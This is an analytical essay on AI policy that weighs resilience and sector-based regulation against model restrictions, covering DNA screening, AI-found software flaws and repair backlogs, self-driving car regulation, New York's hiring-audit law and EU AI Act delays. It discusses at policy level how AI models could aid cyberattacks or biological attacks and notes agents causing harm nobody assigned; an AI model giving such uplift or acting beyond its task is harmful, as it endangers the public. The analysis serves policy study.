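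Another of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Prior testing didn't reveal the problem, so hospitals needed a way to notice it once the tool was in use.

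### Biological attacks

For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the physical steps of a biological attack. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they grant that AI may make information easier to get. But an attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and master laboratory skills that people mostly learn by practice.

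Defenders can intervene at each step. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. Authorities can track who has access to hazardous materials, and scientists can use AI to judge how dangerous a new compound would be. Kapoor and Narayanan also want trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. These measures would also help against a terrorist who had learned from textbooks instead of AI.

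But a failure rate that a company can tolerate for phishing may be far too high for biological attacks, even if attempts are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were ten serious attempts a year and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every defense. The chance of a successful attack would be about 1 percent each year and 39 percent over 50 years.

Recovery is also harder in biology than in software. A program's owner can send the same fix to every computer that runs it, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one by one. Biology could therefore favor attackers even if attackers and defenders learned equally much from AI. Marchant and Stevens themselves classify the modification of flu viruses as a case for precaution because an escaped virus could do catastrophic and irreversible harm. It is unclear how their scheme would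 classify an AI model that could help someone modify a flu virus.

Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that an attacker with a better AI model still needs the DNA and the laboratory. That is persuasive as long as the physical steps remain the hard part. If a model could help a beginner do the laboratory work, that layer of defense would weaken while more people tried to get past the others. Screening of DNA orders is also limited to the suppliers that do it.

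The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA screening as an example of resilience, but describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Screening is worth having on almost any view of AI, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough without limits on the models.

### Finding software flaws

This policy program has the most evidence behind it in software security. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that crash it. Symbolic execution engines work out mathematically which inputs would reach a given part of the code. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and that anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them, funded much of their development, and could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Google has since added language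 models to its fuzzing of open-source software.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that internet worms once did billions of dollars' worth of damage and that 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. Defenders eventually caught up through better browsers and operating systems, faster fixes, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws.

The precedent has two weak points. First, a fuzzer mainly produces crashes, and turning a crash into a break-in has usually taken a skilled person. Second, anyone can read open-source code, so the defenders' main remaining advantage there is that they can change it.

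A much harder test began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure important software before attackers had anything similar. This effort, Project Glasswing, started with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

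*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills that Anthropic had advertised together. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. For finding flaws, the practical gain was unclear.

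The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so organizations were searching much harder than before. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. It also cites AISLE, a startup, which says that certain small open models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

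So the fuzzer precedent applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them, which is where Mythos improved most. But defenders can also use the ability to exploit flaws, because a model that can build a working attack can prove to an engineer that a flaw is real. Epoch AI considers fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity to be Mythos's main advantages for defenders.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. This uncertainty doesn't do much to reassure the schools, hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan already describe as poorly defended.

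The most encouraging example for the resilience approach may be curl, a widely used data transfer tool and one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. The AI model Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools the project had already used. If that is right, well-maintained software can run short of flaws for attackers to find, even with a much newer model.

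### Fixing them

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and repairs as of May.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
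|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. But the backlog tripled, because reports arrived much faster than repairs. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

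The backlog makes the danger look greater than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Many of the real flaws are minor, and maintainers don't intend to fix some of them. Anthropic may also miss repairs that projects don't announce. Still, the company accepts that there is a real problem. In May it said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time.

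Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been repaired by then. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases and probably greatly understates the repair time for the rest.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 flaws fixed by November, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has its own interest in the story. Even by the higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no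 known repair.

VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is good evidence that disclosing the flaws hasn't given criminals many new ways to attack. It is much weaker evidence about what attackers can do with their own AI, because nobody would credit Anthropic with a flaw that a criminal had found first.

Poor reports make the overload worse. In October, Anthropic began offering projects unchecked results from its models as soon as they were ready. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Curl has also changed its rules because it receives so many reports from all sources. Cornelißen writes that since October 26 it has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, where attackers can also read them.

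A repair doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the version people use. Anyone who compares the two can see where the released version is weak, and this comparison, once very hard, is now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the repair is widely installed.

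When a repair is published, attackers are therefore likely to be able to exploit the flaw before slower organizations install the update. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, and a small agency may have nobody assigned to install updates. Better tools for finding flaws could leave such organizations worse off for a time, even as the software improves.

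Organizations with money and staff are doing much better at repairing flaws. Anthropic says its business customers used another of its models to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November from Anthropic's reports. The businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's description of its free scanning service, says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which means that much of the new help goes to the organizations and projects that need it least.

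Some newer efforts try to reduce maintainers' work. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Skilled people still have to do the checking, but maintainers no longer have to do all of it themselves.

Hospitals and small agencies can also take precautions that don't depend on any particular repair. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step, and records detailed enough to reveal an intrusion. These measures cost little compared with rewriting software, and they still work when another layer of defense has failed, which makes them the best available answer to slow repairs.

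### Who has to do the work

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating three steps: identifying the risks that AI creates or worsens, working out possible responses, and carrying out the good ones and measuring whether they helped. They compare this to adapting to climate change, but think adapting to AI is harder because the technology changes so fast and its use can cause harm indirectly.

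Project Glasswing got through the first step very quickly, then slowed down at the third. Its public count is useful because it measures the delay, which hardly anyone can do for society as a whole. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a method of tracing how a shock might happen and then identifying which capacities would help a society cope with it. It also notes that coping can mean preserving a system or changing it. A hospital that restores the same vulnerable network after every attack is resilient only in the first sense.

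AI companies have provided much of the funding so far. Besides the credits for Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). At the same time, it made a newer model, Mythos 5, available for scanning customers' code, but most customers receive only the results and can't use the model directly. OpenAI runs a cybersecurity grant program.

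Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. Relying on AI companies should also trouble them because it lets a few firms decide who gets the best defenses, and they fear such concentrated power.

Governments would have to fill the gap, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States is badly placed to do it. Resilience requires legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies, early-warning systems, and a quick way to get information to thousands of local organizations. They write that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at these tasks, which they blame on decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even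 on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and transparency, although members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks.

The most serious practical objection to the program is that resilience depends on many institutions doing their jobs well at about the same time, whereas the president could restrict a few AI companies with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this makes restrictions tempting. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS wants policymakers to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a national security risk that requires urgent action. A government that can't pass a budget for hospital security seems unlikely to meet that demand through resilience alone.

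Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that relies on restrictions will be worse off when someone gets around them, especially if it has neglected its defenses. They expect open-weight models to match the best closed ones within months. They also think learning to make ordinary policy well would help with every later technology.

That is a convincing reason to build defenses whatever else a government does, but a much weaker reason to forgo restrictions before those defenses exist. Marchant and Stevens allowed for less precaution where a sound system of resilience was already in place, and in late 2026 curl and some large companies were far closer to having one than a typical hospital was. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months could help that hospital a great deal, but only if someone used the time to secure its network.

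## Regulating AI by sector and by use

The normal-technology program relies mostly on use-based regulation, in which rules apply to uses of AI rather than to the model itself. Agencies that already oversee hospitals, banks, roads and workplaces would do most of this work. A hospital, for example, is more likely to secure its network if a regulator with authority over hospitals requires it to.

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans and turns people down because of their race. The harm arises in the lending decision, and the law already forbids this discrimination whether the bank relied on a neural network, a formula or a loan officer. The bank's regulator knows how lenders work, can demand the bank's records and can fine it. The bank is responsible for checking the system because it chose to use the system and can stop using it.

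Model-based rules impose duties on the developer of any model that exceeds a technical threshold, such as a set amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches, regulating AI systems by the risks of their uses and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

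A threshold based on training compute misses many of the systems that affect people most. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these applications use decades-old statistical methods and fairly few variables. Such a model can help put someone in jail, but training it takes too little computing for any frontier-model threshold to cover it.

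Officials can apply a computing threshold before anyone has been hurt, and they only have to watch a few companies. Use-based rules, by contrast, need a deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) that a regulator can find and punish. That works for a bank but not for a criminal gang, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on downstream defenses to counter misuse and on sector rules mainly to prevent accidents and careless deployment.

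People who view AI as a normal technology expect sector rules to work because such rules have ended dangerous competition before. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once cut corners on safety because the consequences fell on workers and customers, who couldn't easily judge the danger. Inspections, standards and liability shifted those consequences back to the companies.

### Cars and stock markets

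Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own software was driving. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, three weeks after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

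Waymo expanded more cautiously, had the best safety results and became the market leader. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause that success. Four companies are too few to establish this, and Waymo also had a long head start and a rich parent company. Tesla, often accused of using its customers as beta testers, was still in business in 2025, although it faced lawsuits and regulatory action. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a regulator who can take cars off the road can stop a company that endangers people.

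Narayanan and Kapoor call this regulation light-touch, but California required companies to get a permit before running driverless cars, which is a form of licensing for a use of AI. Their objection to licensing models must therefore be narrower than an objection to all prior permission. It must rest on the difference between a car on a particular city's streets, which officials can test against a known danger, and a model with uses nobody has yet listed.

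Stock exchanges offer an even simpler point of control. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell to about 9 percent below its previous close, with much of the drop occurring within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since 1988, but the fall didn't trigger them. That June, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in any large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

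The rule can work without a definition of AI because it stops all trading in the stock, and regulators supervise the exchanges and other venues where it takes place. Few other uses of AI can be stopped in a similar way.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each medical device for the specific use its manufacturer states. A company that sells software to detect strokes on brain scans has to provide evidence that it does so, and needs another review if it wants to sell the same software for finding tumors. By 2025 the agency had authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. It authorized many of them because the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often takes no new clinical trial.

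Epic's sepsis tool shows that a product can go unreviewed even when there is a capable regulator. US law exempts some software that advises doctors from review as a medical device, and the tool reached hundreds of hospitals without such a review. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It also raised alerts in 18 percent of stays, although only about 7 percent involved sepsis, so doctors had many false alarms to deal with. In 2022, the FDA took the position that software predicting sepsis does count as a device.

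Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show why hospitals and other high-stakes users are slow to adopt complex AI. It also slightly weakens their argument, because hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before outsiders had tested it. One hospital system discovered the failure because it had the patient records and the statisticians to compare the tool's predictions with diagnoses. A small hospital would probably have noticed only a lot of useless alerts.

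### Why social media escaped

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this approach has failed with social media. The algorithms that choose what appears in a feed are a kind of AI, and many people blame them for serious social harms. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on these algorithms. Market pressure did not make the companies careful, and regulators were slow to act.

Their main explanation is attribution, the ability to trace a harm to a product. When a driverless car hits someone, witnesses know within minutes what happened and whose car it was. When a teenager who spends hours a day on social media becomes depressed, the cause might be the feed, school, family or all three. Nearly all of the teenager's friends use the same products, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the companies hold most of the data. Researchers still disagree after years of work.

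Each step of sector regulation gets harder when harm can't be attributed to a particular company. A regulator can't prove a violation, a court can't assign damages, and customers don't know which company to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor add that transportation has had over a century to develop safety standards. In the first decades of the automobile, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's job.

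Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to gather evidence early. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 takes another approach by settling responsibility in advance. When an approved car is driving itself, a designated company, not the person in the driver's seat, is responsible for how it drives.

Harm from hiring software, like harm from social media, is harder to notice than harm from cars. Rejected applicants seldom learn that software screened them out, and they can't see how it treated anyone else.

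### New York's hiring law

New York City tried to supply the missing evidence with Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

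Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

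These numbers don't prove that nearly every employer is breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, falls outside it, or uses no such tool. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

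The published results are mostly favorable, with 96 percent of the impact ratios in that study's audits above 0.8, but they may not be representative. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, because doing so could invite a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Missing data can also hide a low impact ratio. Suppose 20 more people in the earlier example had applied without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The women's selection rate would then be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often be hiding ratios below 0.8.

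Enforcement was weak as well. The law gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations, so the department depended on complaints from applicants, who had little way of knowing they had grounds to complain. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a state audit in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

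Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that New York left out much of what makes sector regulation work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency with long experience of hiring discrimination, would not normally see the audits, and the city department that enforces the law has to rely on employers to say whether it applies to them. A public register of audits and less discretion for employers over whether they are covered would fix part of this. Still, employer groups helped shape the definitions in this law, which was among the first of its kind, and other use-based laws will face the same lobbying.

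### Britain's regulators and Europe's delay

Britain has come closer than New York to the arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not create a new AI regulator or, at first, any new legal duties. In February 2024 it offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise, a small sum to divide among the bodies responsible for medicine, finance, broadcasting, privacy and competition.

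The results of this flexible design are hard to judge because researchers can't measure compliance with principles that no one is legally required to follow. The government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, so it evidently didn't think sector regulators could cover everything.

The EU chose binding duties but has had trouble putting them into effect. Its AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, document it, and confirm before sale that it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell those affected that AI is involved.

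The duties for the listed purposes were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Days before that, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The text of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance.

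The standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to have complied. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, thinks the amendment merely bought time and calls its changes "more cosmetic than real." That is a little harsh on the parts that deal with overlapping laws. Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and AI safety requirements for machines will come through machinery law instead. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the amendment lets the EU switch off particular AI Act requirements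 where the sector's own law already has similar ones, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome both changes.

No company has yet had to meet the EU's high-risk duties, so nobody can say whether they reduce harm. The delay shows that use-based rules can need a lot of preparation, with separate standards, inspectors and guidance for many kinds of product. Model-based rules are quicker to set up when they cover only a few developers. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. At that time, the duties for hiring software were still a year from taking effect.

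### Badly drawn categories

Narayanan and Kapoor think it may be a mistake to label whole domains such as insurance, benefits or hiring as high-risk, because tasks within a domain can differ more than the domains themselves do. An insurer, for example, might use AI to reject claims or to turn scanned forms into text. Lawmakers also can't list tasks that don't exist yet, and may misclassify them if they set categories in advance.

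The EU's law partly addresses this complaint. It exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment, improve work a person has already finished, or detect unusual patterns in past decisions for a person to review. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines with examples, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) summarizes. The guidelines classify hiring systems as follows.

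| What the software does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants or scores their answers | High-risk |
| Writes a job description and decides which qualifications the job requires | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Can be exempt |
| Extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews | Exempt, but the provider must register it |
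| Flags discriminatory wording in a job description | Not high-risk |

These distinctions are sensible, but they are so fine that a company may need a lawyer to establish that its interview scheduler is harmless. The company must then document that conclusion and register the product. Sorting by task is more accurate than sorting by domain, but it creates more paperwork for products that pose little risk.

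Another complaint is that some laws classify systems only by whether their decisions are fully automated. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human review of every decision as an extreme form of oversight, in which reviewers often approve decisions without scrutiny. A company might do better with software that handles routine cases, passes doubtful ones to a person and undergoes regular audits. If the law puts that system in the same category as one with no oversight, the company gets no legal benefit from the better design.

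New York and the EU err in different directions. An employer in New York can avoid the audit by giving other factors as much weight as the software's score. Under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, although it can help show that the system's task is merely preparatory. The European rule is harder to evade, but it gives companies little reason to improve oversight, because doing so does little to reduce their obligations. A better rule would classify the system by its task and then vary the required safeguards with the quality of the oversight. Regulators would have to judge that quality case by case, which again takes expertise and staff.

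Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against holding model developers responsible for risks that depend on how others deploy their models. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the worry that rules for high-risk AI could grow into a "runaway bureaucracy," but they reject the idea that regulation and adoption are simply opposed.

### Competition and utility rules

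Some harms come from the structure of the AI industry rather than from any one use of AI. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali (2025) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator takes up the phrase "normal technology" to argue for older remedies. Ramzanali divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Public debate concentrates on chips and on problems with applications, such as deepfakes, but Ramzanali is more worried about the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the market.

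Those companies also design chips, build models, sell applications and invest in other AI developers. A startup may therefore have to rent computers from a company that competes with it or owns part of a rival. Ramzanali says that when allocating computing power, cloud companies have already favored firms they invested in.

The proposed remedies come from utility law. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to move their work between clouds. Non-discrimination rules would require a cloud company to offer startups the same terms as its partners. Structural separation, the most drastic option, would stop a company from owning both the cloud and the businesses that depend on it. These remedies are modeled on the regulation of American railroads, which controlled 90 percent of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. States and then the federal government responded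 with rules against discriminatory pricing.

Cloud contracts would be harder to police than railroad rates were. A ton of coal is much the same whoever ships it, but AI developers need different chips in different quantities at different times, and a cloud company can often find a technical excuse for serving one customer first. Even so, the proposal to police these contracts fills a gap in the program. Narayanan and Kapoor fear concentrated power more than AI escaping human control, and a hospital regulator or a highway agency has no power over who owns the computers.

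Utility rules do little to improve safety directly. If they succeed, more companies will be able to train powerful models, which people who fear losing control of AI will see as a drawback.

### Agents, harms without a regulator, and closed models

Regulating AI by sector depends on each use belonging to a sector. A single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as email and a web browser, might answer a company's customers, screen its job applicants and move its money, and no single regulator oversees all three tasks.

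The usual reply is that the law can follow the agent from task to task, as it does with a human employee. The EU takes this approach in the AI Act, under which a company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of one. The draft guidelines also stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting one decision among several programs. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, explains that the exemptions don't apply to a part of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the combined outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Another firm, Freshfields, notes a limited exception for separable parts that do purely procedural work.

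This reply works when a company has chosen the purpose. But a manager could make the company a provider by asking a chatbot to sort CVs, and the company would then have to document a system it never meant to build. The reply is weaker still when an agent does something nobody assigned to it. It doesn't cover an agent that causes damage while its developer is testing it, because no sector regulator oversees AI development itself.

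Other harms come from a clear use of AI but have no obvious regulator. Before AI companions became popular, no agency was responsible for protecting people from a chatbot's flattery. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments can and must regulate such areas as they arise. Social media is a reason to doubt that governments will act promptly, but the EU's response to "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, shows that they can. The Digital Omnibus bans the practice from December 2, 2026.

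The ban also shows how a rule can focus on use without exempting developers. Companies may still develop the ability to generate images, but the ban forbids people to use AI to make the prohibited images and forbids companies to sell systems intended to make them. A company that sells a general image generator also breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and it hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The harm was easy to recognize, often by the victims themselves, so legislators had an easier task than they would with, for example, emotional dependence on a chatbot.

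The remaining difficulty is that deployers often can't inspect the systems they deploy. Most employers covered by Local Law 144 lease their hiring software. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor can typically see the vendor's training data or how the system works, and that the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. The law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

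A deployer can still learn a lot from results. The Michigan researchers discovered that Epic's tool missed most sepsis cases by comparing records of its predictions with what had happened to the patients, without needing Epic's code. A large employer could likewise compare how its software treats different groups, provided it collects the data. This kind of testing finds common failures where someone eventually learns the right answer. It is poor at finding rare ones, and it can't show an employer whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

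In those cases the deployer needs information from the company that built the system. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to supply some of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise focus on regulating use, support transparency duties for developers. A small business has little power to demand this information in a contract with a large AI company, so a rule that places every duty on the deployer will often burden the party least able to comply.

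## Gathering evidence before restricting, and the charge of delay

A hospital or employer that can't inspect the AI it uses needs someone else to find out how that AI fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make gathering this evidence a policy goal in its own right. In their Knight Institute essay, they ask policymakers to judge every AI policy by whether it will produce useful information, as well as by its benefits and risks. They call rules written mainly to produce such information "evidence-seeking policies."

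Narayanan and Kapoor begin by proposing that governments fund more useful research on risks, including joint projects by researchers who disagree about the danger. They think safety researchers concentrate on what models could do and neglect what people do with them, so hardly anyone knows how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it mostly contains failures that journalists noticed and found interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to report failures, and the law to protect employees who reveal dangers and outsiders who test models.

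Wanting more evidence doesn't always favor one policy over another. Open-weight models help outside researchers because anyone can examine them, but closed models make it easier to monitor how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention both effects but don't say which matters more.

### Marginal risk

Governments can also tell researchers which evidence would be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as a search engine.

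In a hypothetical trial, 100 beginners try to write a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus, using only textbooks and a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also use a chatbot, and 12 succeed. The chatbot's marginal contribution is 2 successes in 100. A regulator who looked only at the second group would blame the chatbot for all 12 successes, though 10 would probably have happened without it.

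The result depends on the baseline. If each new model helps two more beginners in 100 succeed, no single release looks alarming when researchers compare it only with the one before. But after ten releases, the number who succeed would have risen from 10 to 30. Researchers can avoid this problem by always comparing new models with the technology people had before chatbots. That doesn't help much with loss of control, because no earlier technology offers a useful comparison.

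Asking for evidence of marginal risk can also become a reason to do nothing. In 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. That understanding would first require research, much of which depends on access that only AI companies can give.

### What California's experts recommended

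*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed official case for evidence-seeking policy. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models, and asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. The working group published its report in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, later founded STABL with Narayanan and Kapoor.

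The working group took no position on any bill. It described its approach as "trust but verify," and began with how little outsiders know. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on openness. On average, they earned 34 percent for disclosing information about training data, 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models after release.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers publish more about their data, safety practices, security and testing before release. They also wanted a "safe harbor" for outside testers, because many companies' terms of service forbid the tests needed to find flaws, so a researcher who looks for dangerous behavior risks a ban or a lawsuit. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not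 be breaking any law.

The working group proposed a system for reporting harms that appear after release, like those in medicine and aviation. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Lawmakers designing such a system for AI would have to decide what counts as an incident, what a report must contain, who must file one and who can read it.

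Bommasani and colleagues did not want governments to wait for injuries before acting. They pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous harm, and they counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence.

In July 2025 the journal Science published a shorter article by twenty scholars, again led by Bommasani and now including Narayanan. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release, protection for outside researchers and stronger downstream defenses. They also called for if-then protocols, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on such a plan.

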